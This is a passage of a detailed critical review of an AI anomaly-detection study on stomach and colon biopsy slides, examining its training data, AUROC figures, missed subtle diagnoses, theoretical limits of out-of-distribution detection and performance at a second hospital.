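Colon and small intestine have the same stain and similar glands. To separate them, a network has to use finer details, such as the shape of the glands and the finger-like folds of the small intestine. These details are more likely to change in disease than the overall colour. The network will also be unsure about many patches, so the corrections stay large. For example, an auxiliary patch with a score of 0.6 still produces a rate with a size of 0.4.

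Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar with text. Their detectors worked much better after they processed the auxiliary text to resemble the familiar text more closely. But when they gave difficult auxiliary images extra weight, the detector got better at finding the hardest anomalies and slightly worse at finding crude ones, such as random noise. This is a good reason to use both similar and dissimilar tissue, as the biopsy team did.

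*Learning image representations for anomaly detection* (2022) studied mouse livers and also used tissue from other organs. It suggests that reliably detecting small, localised anomalies may need a more complex auxiliary task, so harder comparisons may matter most when a lesion is small.

Auxiliary images that resemble the familiar ones can be a poor choice when there are very few of them. Liznerski and colleagues trained classifiers with only one auxiliary photograph and searched for the best and worst choices. Across ten kinds of photograph, AUROC averaged 75.5% with the best choices and 26.3% with the worst, far below chance. The worst images often had colours similar to those of the familiar images. The biopsy models had millions of auxiliary patches, so no single patch could harm their performance this much.

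### How many slides are enough?

Dippel and colleagues trained models on 1, 10 and 100 slides of common findings, and on all the training slides, using the same number of training steps each time. Performance levelled off at about 100 slides, with only a marginal gain from roughly ten times as many. At the study's average of about 3,100 patches per case, 100 slides would provide about 310,000 patches. The team concluded that the method should be practical to adapt to other organs, since a hospital can easily collect 100 slides of common findings.

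This probably underestimates what a reliable system needs. Autoimmune gastritis, the least common of the six frequent stomach findings, accounts for only 18 of the 961 frequent slides. A random sample of 100 has about a one in seven chance of containing none, and a model trained on such a sample might flag every patient with the condition. The AUROC would barely change, falling by at most 1.9 points, because so few slides are affected. A hospital would do better to make sure every frequent finding is well represented than to rely on a total of 100.

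The hospital would also need auxiliary slides. The swapping experiments suggest that a few hundred from its own laboratory could be enough if they came from a similar organ, since the small-intestine set had only 283. But the team did not report training a model on a small frequent set and a small auxiliary set together.

The choice of training penalty mattered much less than the choice of auxiliary set. Besides the plain classifier and hypersphere classification, the team tried Deep SAD, which pulls frequent patches towards a centre and pushes auxiliary ones away from it. The three methods differed in AUROC by only 0.2 points on colon slides and 1.2 points on stomach slides, while changing the auxiliary set moved the AUROC on colon slides by almost 40 points.

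### Had the model trained on disease?

Cheng's headline describes the AI as working "despite no targeted disease training". The word "targeted" matters because the training images did include disease.

Many of the frequent findings are diseases. Of the 961 frequent stomach slides, 731 (76%) show gastritis. The colon model trained on hyperplastic polyps and on sessile serrated lesions, which can develop into cancer. The models learned to treat these diseases as familiar, so this training does not explain how they detected infrequent findings.

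Using tissue from one gut organ as an anomaly for the other is more of a concern. The stomach tissue shown to the colon model probably included gastritis. Of the 100 infrequent colon slides, 52 show inflammation, and inflamed colon and inflamed stomach both contain many white blood cells. The colon model may therefore have had some indirect training in detecting inflammation. But it did just as well when small intestine was its only auxiliary tissue, so the gastritis does not seem to have been necessary.

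The auxiliary slides from other organs also included diseased tissue. If that tissue included breast and lung cancers, the stomach model had trained on cancer types it later had to detect as metastases. The Berlin stomach test set has five slides of metastatic breast cancer and one of metastatic lung cancer.

These six slides cannot account for the headline result. The AUROC is roughly the average, over the 100 infrequent slides, of the percentage of frequent slides that each one outranks. Suppose the six slides outranked every frequent slide only because of the auxiliary cancers. To give an overall AUROC of 95.0%, the other 94 slides would still have to average:

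(95.0 − 6) / 0.94 = 94.7%

Excluding all 12 metastases in the same way gives 94.3%.

Training on prostate or kidney cancer might help a model detect stomach cancer, because cancers from different organs often look alike, with crowded, dark and irregular nuclei. Of the 100 infrequent stomach slides, 60 show malignant tumours. Two results give reason to doubt that this similarity explains most of the performance. The TCGA slides, which were mostly cancer, gave worse results as an auxiliary set than any of the Charité sets on patches from either organ. The small intestine also worked very well as the only auxiliary organ, although cancer is rare there. At the rate in the Cambridge audit of duodenal biopsies, the 283 slides would include about two cancers. Neither result is conclusive, because the TCGA slides came from other laboratories and the Berlin slides may have had a higher rate of cancer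 than the Cambridge biopsies. A direct test would compare a model trained with only healthy auxiliary tissue with one trained with both healthy and diseased tissue from the same organs.

CTransPath, the network that the team adapted, had also been trained on images of disease. Wang and colleagues had pretrained it on 29,763 slides from TCGA and 2,457 from PAIP, a Korean collection. The slides covered 32 cancer subtypes, and 900 of the PAIP slides were from colorectal cancers, the most common single diagnosis among the infrequent colon slides. The instructions published with Wang and colleagues' code are to download all the slides in both collections. So although Dippel and colleagues kept TCGA's stomach and colon cancers out of their auxiliary set, they started from a network that had already trained on such images.

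This pretraining used no diagnoses, but it may still have made cancer easier to separate from normal tissue. With outlier exposure, a small network (ResNet-18) performed competitively without any pretraining, which largely removes this concern for that method.

The concern is more serious for nearest-neighbour scoring, which relies entirely on the pretrained embeddings. The team also tried this method with a small network pretrained only on frequent findings. Its slide AUROC was 91.54% for the stomach and 80.79% for the colon, compared with 95.09% and 90.39% for CTransPath. Some of this gap may come from CTransPath's exposure to cancer images, but CTransPath is also larger and was trained on far more tissue.

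The test slides may have influenced the models indirectly as well. The team compared auxiliary sets by their performance on the Berlin test slides, and gave those results as the reason for the half-and-half sampling. Choosing a design this way can make it look slightly better than it would on new slides. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their settings with one group of anomalies and testing on others. The effect here is probably small, because several auxiliary sets gave similar results.

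The table summarises which material the outlier-exposure models had trained on when they came to the test.

| Material | Used in training? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tissue from the organ being tested | Yes | Frequent |
| Common diseases of that organ | Yes, except low-grade colon adenomas | Frequent |
| Healthy and diseased tissue from other organs | Yes | Auxiliary |
| Public cancer slides, including colorectal cancer | Only to pretrain CTransPath | None |
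| Infrequent findings from the organ being tested | No, apart from the public slides above | None |

The method can still reasonably be called zero-shot, which means performing a task on a category without labelled training examples. The colon model's training data included no colon cancers labelled as anomalies, and the stomach model's included no stomach lymphomas labelled as anomalies. The auxiliary labels also contained no information about health. Healthy and cancerous prostates got the same label, so the labels could not teach the model that cancer is abnormal.

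Researchers already use "zero-shot" for systems with much more indirect exposure. Liznerski and colleagues applied it to an anomaly detector for photographs that used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. The detector compared each photograph with two captions, one naming the normal category and the other reading "a photo of something". Without further training, it reached an AUROC of 99.88% on 30 kinds of photograph. Liznerski and colleagues warned that CLIP's training images might overlap with the anomalies in the test, although CLIP's developers had found that removing overlapping images made little difference to its accuracy on average.

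The description fits metastatic breast cancer least well, because the auxiliary slides may have included primary breast cancer. It fits colon damage caused by the drug sevelamer much better, because that damage is unlikely to appear in slides of other organs or in a public cancer archive.

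## How well did it detect infrequent diseases?

The best model detected cancers very well and other infrequent findings fairly well. On the Berlin slides, outlier exposure reached a slide AUROC of 95.04% for the stomach and 91.01% for the colon. For cancers alone, it reached 97.7% and 96.9%. These figures are averages over broad groups, and 45 of the 55 diagnoses in those groups had five slides or fewer.

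### The Berlin test slides

The appendix tables of *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* give numbers of slides, as does Allerton (2024) in *AI Versus GI Disease*, a news item in the trade magazine *The Pathologist*. The 5,423 cases mentioned in the paper's abstract are therefore not necessarily 5,423 tested biopsies. The total is divided as follows.

| Slides | Number | Use |
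|---|---|---|
| Berlin, frequent findings | 1,973 | Training and testing |
| Berlin, infrequent findings | 200 | Testing only |
| Auxiliary, mostly other organs | 2,901 | Training only |
| Munich | 349 | Separate test in a second hospital |
| Total | 5,423 | |

The headline AUROCs therefore come from 2,173 slides, of which only 200 show the diseases that the system is meant to find.

The team used five-fold cross-validation. It divided the frequent slides into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once. For the stomach, each model trained on about 769 frequent slides and was tested on the other 192 or so. No model trained on infrequent slides, so all 100 for each organ were available for testing every model. The headline figure is the average of the five results.

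The infrequent slides fall into four groups:

| Group | Stomach slides | Stomach diagnoses | Colon slides | Colon diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 60 | 19 | 31 | 5 |
| Other growths | 22 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Inflammation | 12 | 2 | 52 | 10 |
| Other | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 100 | 22 |

Allerton describes the infrequent findings as "rare disease entities", but colorectal cancer and two long-term inflammatory bowel diseases, ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease, account for 46 of the 100 colon slides with infrequent findings. Whether a finding counts as infrequent depends on the organ. Hyperplastic polyps, which are benign growths, are frequent in the colon (139 slides) but infrequent in the stomach (four slides).

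Some of the infrequent findings are harmless, such as xanthomas (small deposits of fat-filled cells in the stomach lining) and pseudomelanosis coli (a brown discolouration of the colon, often caused by laxatives). The AUROC gives a slide of either the same weight as a slide of lymphoma, so it measures how well the model finds unusual tissue, which is only loosely related to how much harm the model could prevent.

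The test was still much broader than earlier ones. According to the preprint, nearly all previous studies of anomaly detection in histopathology looked for a single disease, such as breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The best AUROC on that task was 94.7%. Zehnder and colleagues looked for three kinds of damage in mouse livers, but had only 50 slides. AUROCs from different tests are not strictly comparable, but reaching 95% across 33 stomach diagnoses is more impressive than reaching a similar score for one disease.

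### How much did outlier exposure help?

The best method that uses no auxiliary slides reached 94.95% for the stomach and 89.76% for the colon. Outlier exposure scored 0.09 percentage points higher for the stomach and 1.25 higher for the colon.

Both gaps are small. Each of the 100 infrequent slides contributes one hundredth of the AUROC, so the stomach gap would vanish if one infrequent slide outranked 9% fewer of the frequent ones. The colon gap equals the change from moving one infrequent slide from the bottom of the ranking to the top and a second a quarter of the way up.

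The appendix has results for comparing all three methods on both patches and slides. These results differ slightly from the five-fold averages. In the table, all three methods start from CTransPath, and AUROCs are in per cent.

| Method | Stomach slides | Colon slides | Stomach patches | Colon patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 95.09 | 90.39 | 87.16 | 84.30 |
| One-class fine-tuning | 93.52 | 88.93 | 89.56 | 86.24 |
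| Outlier exposure | 94.40 | 91.49 | 90.90 | 90.38 |

In these results, nearest neighbours did better than outlier exposure on stomach slides. Only the colon figures give any reason to prefer outlier exposure for sorting slides, and that reason is weak.

Outlier exposure has a clearer advantage on individual patches. When a colon patch from an abnormal area is paired with one showing a frequent finding, nearest neighbours ranks the two in the wrong order about 16 times in 100, compared with about 10 for outlier exposure. This difference matters more for the heatmap, which is supposed to direct the pathologist to the right part of the slide, than for the slide score, which uses only the highest-scoring tenth of the patches. A method can miss much of a tumour and still rank the slide correctly if it gives high scores to enough of the rest.

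The patch results also depend on where people drew the borders of disease. Even a slide with cancer contains plenty of ordinary tissue, so the diagnosis alone does not show which patches are abnormal. Prenißl and Klauschen, who also helped to design the study, annotated the slides. In the published examples, red outlines mark the areas that determine the diagnosis, and yellow outlines mark other abnormal areas, such as inflamed tissue next to a tumour. Independent annotators would probably draw some borders differently, especially in inflamed tissue that changes gradually, but this seems unlikely to account for a six-point gap between methods tested on the same patches.

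Choosing by test results was a minor concern for the auxiliary slides, but it matters more for nearest neighbours. *Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared anomaly detectors on four medical datasets and looked for ways to choose a model using only normal images, so that the supposedly unknown abnormalities could not influence the choice.

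Dippel and colleagues tried seven networks as sources of embeddings and, in the main paper, reported the one that did best on the Berlin test. On slides, the best of the seven beat the worst by more than 20 points in both organs. A hospital without a collection of infrequent diseases would not have known which network to pick. It might reasonably have picked HIPT, a network trained on 104 million images covering 33 types of cancer. HIPT scored 87.31% for the stomach and 85.84% for the colon.

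For outlier exposure, the team chose a final version that varied the colours of the training images as well as cropping them randomly. Adding the colour changes lowered the score on Berlin's stomach slides from 95.77% to 94.40% but improved results on slides from Munich.

### Cancers and everything else

Allerton reports the separate figures for cancers, 97.7% in the stomach and 96.9% in the colon. They make it possible to work out how the model did on everything else, assuming that the team compared every group with the same frequent slides. The overall AUROC is then the average of the group AUROCs, weighted by the number of slides. Cancers make up 60% of the infrequent stomach slides, so if a is the AUROC for the other 40%:

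0.60 × 97.7 + 0.40 × a = 95.04

This gives an a of about 91%. The same calculation gives about 88% for the colon, where cancers make up 31%. So in both organs, the model lost nearly four times as many comparisons on other findings as on cancers.

Most of the other colon slides (52 of 69) show inflammation. The model's AUROC for colon inflammation is at least about 85%, which is what it would be if the model had ranked the remaining 17 slides perfectly. For the 22 non-cancerous growths in the stomach, the AUROC is at least about 84%.

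The lower AUROC for the colon is partly a result of which diseases the team collected. If 60% of the infrequent colon slides had been cancers, as in the stomach, the same model would have reached:

0.60 × 96.9 + 0.40 × 88.4 = 93.5%

That would close more than half of the four-point gap between the organs. A hospital whose infrequent colon findings were 10% cancer and 90% other conditions would get about 89%. The AUROC depends on the mix of infrequent findings, but not on how common they are overall. The Berlin mix is somewhat artificial because slides were added from old archives.

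Allerton also mistakenly calls the headline AUROCs "95 percent accuracy" and "91 percent" accuracy. Accuracy is the share of slides that a system classifies correctly at a chosen threshold. Software that never flagged anything would be right about all 1,012 frequent colon slides and wrong about the 100 infrequent ones, so its accuracy would be 91.0% for the colon, and it would be 90.6% for the stomach. Its AUROC would be 50%, since it would give every slide the same score. An AUROC of 91% is therefore a much better result on these slides than an accuracy of 91%.

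### What can a single slide show?

Of the 55 diagnoses in the Berlin tables, 23 have only one slide. Seven diagnoses, including squamous cell carcinoma and parasitic worms, appear in both organs, so there are 48 different diagnoses. The results depend heavily on a few common ones. Six diagnoses supply 52 of the 100 infrequent stomach slides, and four supply 52 of the 100 from the colon.

The preprint gives an AUROC for each diagnosis, including those with only one slide. One of these is hepatoid adenocarcinoma, a stomach cancer that looks like liver tissue. Its slide AUROC is the percentage of frequent slides that this one slide outranks. If the figure were 99%, the model would have done very well for that patient, but the next patient's tumour might be harder to detect because it is smaller or looks less like liver.

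Cross-validation does not solve this problem, because all five models score the same slide from one patient. If they agree, the standard deviation across their scores is small. This shows that the result does not depend much on which frequent slides a model trained on, but it doesn't show how the disease varies between patients.

A simple calculation shows how many slides a claim about one disease would need. Imagine that a laboratory sets a threshold and the system flags every slide of a disease. If the system's true sensitivity for that disease is s, the chance of flagging all n slides is sⁿ. The lowest sensitivity that would still produce a perfect result one time in 20 is:

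sⁿ = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/n)

| Group of slides | Slides | Lowest plausible sensitivity after a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatoid adenocarcinoma, stomach | 1 | 5% |
| Neuroendocrine tumour, stomach | 4 | 47% |
| Ulcer, stomach | 11 | 76% |
| Colorectal cancer | 23 | 88% |
| All stomach cancers | 60 | 95% |

Even if the system detected all four neuroendocrine tumours, it could still miss half of such tumours in practice. The figure for all stomach cancers is much more reassuring, but it applies only to a mix of cancers similar to the one tested, and the system could still miss most cases of one type.

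A failure on one disease can be just as hard to see in the overall AUROC. Moving the only slide of sevelamer damage from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the colon AUROC by one point.

The overall figures are fairly precise. The random error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. If the percentage of frequent slides that each infrequent stomach slide outranks has a standard deviation of 15 points, the error is 15 / √100 = 1.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 92% to 98%. If the standard deviation for the colon is 20 points, the interval would run from about 87% to 95%.

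The diagnoses with only one slide each are also more useful together than separately. The system is meant to flag diseases it was not trained on, and 23 slides of 23 diseases test that better than 23 slides of one disease. A high average across them would be good evidence that the method works for varied diseases, though it would not establish the sensitivity for any one disease.

### No comparison with pathologists

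The preprint does not compare the system with pathologists reading the same slides. The system's AUROCs measure agreement with diagnoses that pathologists had already made, so they cannot show whether the system would outperform a pathologist or help one.

A slide counts as infrequent in the test only if someone recognised the disease, which is a particular problem for the abstract's claim that anomaly detection can "reduce missed diagnoses". If a pathologist had overlooked a small lymphoma and reported gastritis, and nobody corrected the error later, the slide would count as a frequent finding. A high score from the model would then be treated as a mistake, even though it was correct. Such errors would have little effect on the AUROC, since ten of them among the 961 frequent stomach slides could lower it by only about one point. But the system would be most valuable for catching these errors,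 and the test can't measure whether it does.

The team showed heatmaps to pathologists and published examples beside the hand-drawn outlines. These help check whether the model highlights the right tissue, but they do not measure whether a pathologist with a heatmap finds more disease or works faster. To test this, researchers could have pathologists read the same slides with and without the system, then compare both sets of readings with an expert panel's diagnoses.

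The preprint also reports no prospective test, in which the system would score new biopsies as they arrived. Such a test would include the natural mix of diseases, with no cases added from the archives, and the laboratory would have to fix a threshold in advance.

Cheng gives the study an evidence rating of "2 (Good)", which seems fair for a large retrospective test but is not approval for clinical use. LMU noted that pathologists would still have to confirm the diseases the system identified. A year after the journal publication, Dippel (2025) wrote that pathology AI had not yet moved from research into routine diagnosis. That assessment appears in *Towards robust generalizable machine learning models for computational pathology*, a thesis that includes the biopsy work.

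## What did it miss, and could it be expected to catch any disease?

The model's clearest weaknesses were in the colon. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel and colleagues report trouble with pseudomelanosis coli, intestinal spirochaetosis, collagenous colitis, lymphocytic colitis, and glands distorted by inflammation. Cheng calls these "subtle histological changes". Because an AUROC involves no threshold, a miss here means that a slide scored about as low as slides with frequent findings.

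| Finding | What the pathologist sees | Does it affect treatment? | Berlin colon slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudomelanosis coli | Brown pigment in cells below the surface | No | 3 |
| Intestinal spirochaetosis | A thin blue fringe of bacteria on the surface | Sometimes | 3 |
| Collagenous colitis | A thickened band of collagen under the surface | Yes | 4 |
| Lymphocytic colitis | Too many lymphocytes among the surface cells | Yes | 4 |
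| Distorted glands | Branched, shortened or unevenly spaced glands | Often | Part of other diagnoses |

The four named conditions make up 14 of the 100 infrequent colon slides. If the model had ranked all 14 no better than chance, they would account for 7 of the 9 points by which its colon AUROC fell short of a perfect score.

### Faint and thin changes

In pseudomelanosis coli, scavenger cells in the colon lining fill with brown pigment, usually after long use of laxatives such as senna. The pigment is harmless and fades when the patient stops taking the laxatives, so missing it does little harm. Pathologists recognise the condition by its colour, but the team trained the model to rely less on colour by randomly shifting the colours of the training patches and turning about a fifth of them grey. This was meant to help the model handle slides from other laboratories, but it may also have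 made the model less sensitive to brown pigment.

Intestinal spirochaetosis is an infection with spiral-shaped bacteria that attach to the surface of the colon and form a fringe. *The Basophilic Fringe*, a case report, gives a prevalence of about 1% in colon biopsies. The fringe is about three thousandths of a millimetre thick, or six pixels at the study's resolution. Even a fringe spanning a patch 250 pixels wide would fill little more than 2% of the image. Pathologists can confirm the infection with a silver stain called Warthin-Starry, which makes the bacteria stand out. They can also overlook the fringe, so some of the slides used to teach the model what normal colon looks like may have contained it.

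Many people with spirochaetosis have no symptoms. In *A Case of Human Intestinal Spirochetosis Diagnosed During Screening Colonoscopy*, Alnimer, Zakaria and Warren (2021) consider watching and waiting usually acceptable, though the antibiotic metronidazole has helped some patients with symptoms. Patients with *Brachyspira pilosicoli* are more likely to have diarrhoea, and to get better on metronidazole, than patients with *Brachyspira aalborgi*. *Intestinal Spirochetosis* describes three patients whose doctors managed the infection differently, and notes that the guidelines remain open-ended. A miss therefore matters most for a patient with unexplained diarrhoea, especially one with HIV or a weakened immune system.

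Collagenous and lymphocytic colitis are more worrying. Both cause chronic watery diarrhoea and often respond to budesonide, a steroid. The colon usually looks normal or nearly normal through the endoscope, so the diagnosis depends on the biopsy. In collagenous colitis, the band of collagen under the surface cells is typically more than 10 microns thick, compared with a few microns in healthy tissue. In lymphocytic colitis, pathologists usually look for at least 20 lymphocytes per 100 surface cells. Healthy colon also has collagen and lymphocytes there, but in smaller amounts, so the model would have to detect a difference in quantity.

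Dippel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to diagnoses that need special stains, which the model never receives. This explanation is weaker than it seems for collagenous colitis, because the routine H&E stain is enough to diagnose most cases and extra stains are for difficult ones (Kiudelis 2026, *Diagnostic Pathology*). The images the model receives therefore contain most of the relevant information, but the model does not use it well.

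### Changes that do not fit in a patch

Glands in a healthy colon stand side by side like test tubes in a rack. Long-standing inflammation makes them branch, shorten and drift apart, and the distortion can remain after the inflammation has settled. Pathologists use it to tell chronic conditions such as ulcerative colitis, which often need years of treatment, from a brief infection. The disease is visible in the spacing and direction of many glands together, but a patch may show only a few, each of which could look normal. A biopsy with active inflammation also contains other signs, such as white blood cells inside the glands, so the hardest slides are probably those from patients whose disease is inactive.

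The slide score cannot make up for this because it ignores where the patches are on the slide, so shuffling them would not change the score.

The cells of a leiomyoma, a benign tumour of smooth muscle, look like ordinary muscle, and a pathologist often needs to see the size and setting of the growth to recognise it. The Berlin collection has two leiomyomas, one from the stomach and one from the colon. Both got fairly high slide scores, but apparently only because smooth muscle of any kind tends to score slightly higher than the lining of the gut.

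Suppose muscle patches score 0.35, whether they are healthy or from a leiomyoma, and patches of lining score 0.15. A slide with 900 leiomyoma patches out of 1,000 scores 0.35. A healthy deep biopsy with 150 muscle patches gets the same score, because its 100 highest-scoring patches are all muscle. The model can rank both above a shallow biopsy, but it can't tell the tumour from healthy muscle. With only two leiomyoma slides, a good AUROC could simply mean that most of the other biopsies were shallow.

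### Why low-grade adenomas were a special case

In a low-grade adenoma, the nuclei are longer and darker than normal but still fairly orderly, while the cells and glands in a high-grade adenoma are more disorganised. Because this change is gradual, as it is in Barrett's oesophagus, the team left low-grade adenomas out of training.

Treating them as anomalies would have filled the laboratory's list of flagged cases with a very common finding, so the team still classed them as frequent in the test. A high score for one of them therefore counted as a mistake.

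Dippel and colleagues report that this worked, with high detection rates for potentially cancerous findings and low scores for low-grade adenomas. The adenomas scored low because they resemble the deep part of normal colon glands, and a similar resemblance might not exist in another organ.

The eight high-grade adenomas in the Berlin collection are a harder test than the overall AUROC suggests. Almost a third of the frequent slides they have to outrank are low-grade adenomas. A model that ranked high-grade adenomas above every other frequent slide, but could not tell them from low-grade ones, would get an AUROC of about 84% on them:

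1 − ½ × (321 / 1,012) = 0.84

A low score does not mean the tissue is healthy. Low-grade adenomas are supposed to score low because they are common, but doctors remove them and may bring the patient back for another colonoscopy. A person or another system still has to diagnose them.

*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with four large pathology models, used to classify breast slides ranging from benign changes to invasive cancer. All four models misclassified 40% of the slides with atypical (intermediate) lesions, compared with 6% of the benign slides and 12% of the malignant ones. One of these lesions, atypical ductal hyperplasia, differs from a low-grade early cancer mainly in its extent, and the dividing line is about 2 millimetres or two duct spaces. As with a leiomyoma, nobody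 can measure that extent in a single small field. The classifiers had trained on labelled examples of every category, so labels alone do not remove the difficulty.

### Small lesions get diluted

A model can score every tumour patch correctly and still miss the tumour. Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches, so that its score is the average of the top 100. A small tumour covers 20 patches, each scoring 0.95, and the other 80 patches in the top 100 score 0.30:

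(20 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.43

Many slides with gastritis could score higher than that. With a threshold of 0.60, the tumour would have to cover at least 47 patches, or nearly 5% of the slide, before the software flagged it. The small tumour would still appear as a bright spot on the heatmap, but a pathologist would have to open the heatmap to see it.

Hernandez and colleagues observed dilution directly, although their models combined patches differently. They inserted embeddings of flat epithelial atypia, an early duct abnormality, into benign slides. The abnormality affected the result less as the amount of benign tissue grew. In their atypical slides, the lesion that determined the diagnosis covered a median of 0.17% of the slide, which would be about two patches in 1,000.

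Lesions in gut biopsies usually take up a larger share of the tissue, because the endoscopist aims at suspicious areas and the pieces are small. The high AUROCs for cancer suggest that dilution did not hide many of the tested cancers. Dilution is more likely to hide signet-ring-cell cancer, which can spread through the stomach wall as scattered single cells, and tumour cells confined to lymph vessels, a diagnosis with only one Berlin slide.

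Averaging only the top 1% of patches would raise the score in the example to 0.95. But that score would depend on ten patches, and the preprint's measurements show that folds and other artefacts tend to score higher than normal tissue. A laboratory would catch more small tumours but also get more false alarms.

### The claim to detect any alteration

The preprint's abstract makes a much broader claim than what the AUROCs measure. It states that "by design" the method "can be expected to detect any pathological alteration in the diagnostic tail" (the infrequent findings), including rare cancers and metastases.

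The argument that the model could catch any disease is reasonable up to a point. The model was not limited to a list of diseases, and the auxiliary slides were meant to give it a tight boundary around the frequent findings, so that anything unusual would fall outside. It also did well on a wide range of diseases it had not trained on, so the team had some basis for expecting it to do well on others.

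The team's own results contradict the claim that the AI could be expected to catch any disease. Four of the 22 infrequent colon diagnoses were exceptions: pseudomelanosis, spirochaetosis and the two forms of colitis. The claim is much better supported for rare cancers and metastases, though many of the tested cancers had only one slide.

The misses also reveal a gap in the argument, because the model can use only the differences that its embedding preserves. If a healthy patch and a diseased patch have the same embedding, they get the same anomaly score, whatever scoring rule the developers choose. Outlier exposure trains the network to distinguish colon from other organs, which does not particularly require it to preserve a difference such as a slightly thicker band of collagen.

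Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this with photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to sort images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its embeddings to detect images of dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped heavily.

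They also estimated how much information the embeddings contained. For each network, they trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector could not train on the unfamiliar ones. They treated this classifier's errors as a limit on how well any distance-based detector could do with those embeddings. On a difficult set of photographs, even the largest network lost more than 5 points of AUROC because of this limit.

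An embedding can also capture a difference that is too small to stand out in the score. Suppose an embedding has 500 numbers, and the squared distance from a healthy patch to its nearest neighbour is usually between 80 and 120. If a fringe of bacteria adds 9 to this distance, most infected patches will still be within the healthy range. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the embedding, the AUROC of a distance-based method rose by more than 10 points on average. But they had to use the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

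Their criticism mainly concerns networks trained only on familiar classes, so it applies more directly to nearest-neighbour scoring than to outlier exposure. However, they also tested a network more like the biopsy model, with an extra class for unfamiliar images. The familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Collagenous colitis may be hard to detect for the same reason, since it looks far more like normal colon than like kidney or prostate. But using only two outlier classes is a very harsh test, and the biopsy team used millions of patches from many organs.

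### Is a universal detector possible?

Theory rules out a detector that works for every possible disease. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether a detector trained only on familiar data can get as close as we like to the best possible AUROC, given enough examples. They require the average shortfall to shrink towards zero as the number of training examples n grows:

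E[best possible AUROC − AUROC after training on n examples] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0

This has to hold for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove it cannot when familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap freely.

Suppose, for example, that the collagen band in familiar tissue has four possible thicknesses, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally common, and that there are four diseases, each of which always shows a different one of these thicknesses. A detector that ranks 4 as most suspicious gets an AUROC of 87.5% for the disease with thickness 4, counting ties as half. For the other three, it gets 62.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%, from the thickness it ranks as next most suspicious to the one it ranks as least. The average is 50% whatever order the detector uses. More slides of familiar tissue cannot help, because they contain no information about which disease will turn up.

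If a fifth disease always has a thickness of 9, the detector can score 100% by ranking every thickness it wasn't trained on highest. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD [out-of-distribution] detection algorithm". Many cancers are like the fifth disease because they destroy the tissue's normal structure, while a leiomyoma viewed one patch at a time is more like the other four.

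These are worst-case results, and they are negative partly because of how they define learning. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker definition, which does not require one amount of training data to be enough for every case, and several of the negative results become positive. For a hospital, this would mean that more slides might eventually solve a difficult case, but nobody could promise in advance how many. In the biopsy study, performance levelled off at about 100 slides of frequent findings, so collecting more of them seems unlikely to fix the misses.

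Le Lan and Dinh reach a related conclusion about detectors that treat improbable images as anomalies. They prove that the same data can be re-described, without losing any information, so that a normal example and an anomaly swap their probability densities while the overall distribution stays the same. Even perfect knowledge of how common each image is would therefore not determine which images are anomalous. That also requires an assumption about what anomalies look like, which Le Lan and Dinh recommend making explicit, for instance by comparing familiar data with a chosen background distribution.

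Outlier exposure does roughly this, with the auxiliary slides as the background. The choice is sensible, but it relies on a guess that disease will look more like other tissue than like the frequent findings. So the model can be expected "by design" to detect diseases that do look more like other tissue, provided they affect enough patches.

### Could the misses be fixed?

Dippel and colleagues propose combining several magnifications so that the model gets both fine detail and the surrounding tissue. This should help with distorted glands and leiomyomas. Using only a lower magnification would make other misses worse, because at a quarter of the magnification, each pixel covers 2 microns instead of half a micron, and the fringe of bacteria shrinks from six pixels to one or two.

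According to *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology*, two earlier groups also extracted features at several scales to improve anomaly detection in tissue images. In the breast study, however, adding a ring of surrounding tissue one patch wide did not help, even though diagnosis there depends partly on the extent of a lesion. The ring may have been too narrow to make a difference.

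The biopsy team also suggests training with a few labelled anomalies. *AnomalyMatch* (Gómez, 2025) started with five to ten and reached an AUROC of 96% on everyday photographs and 89% on images of galaxies. The software also learned from unlabelled images, and a person could correct its mistakes between rounds of training. These figures may not hold for tissue, where the differences between normal and abnormal are often much smaller.

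The breast results give more relevant support. Hernandez and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each difficult distinction, using outlined and labelled lesions, and AUROC rose by 6 to 29 points compared with showing the original model only the lesion. A single classifier trained on the same lesions for all seven categories improved only one distinction. This suggests adding a dedicated detector for collagenous colitis to the biopsy system, and the Munich archive alone supplied 12 slides of that disease. The detector would fix a known miss, but it would not help with a subtle disease that nobody had thought to label.

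## Does it work in another hospital, or does it react to how slides are made?

The Berlin models worked almost as well on stomach slides from Munich but noticeably less well on colon slides. Without retraining, outlier exposure reached a slide AUROC of 94.5% for the stomach and 85.88% for the colon, compared with 95.04% and 91.01% in Berlin. Testing at another hospital is particularly important for an anomaly detector, because a slide can look unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to disease.

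### How preparation changes an image

Laboratories differ in how they preserve, slice and stain tissue, and in which scanner they use. A thick slice takes up more dye and looks darker, and dyes fade in storage. According to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review from October 2026, models can learn these differences instead of the signs of disease, especially when the differences coincide with the diagnosis.

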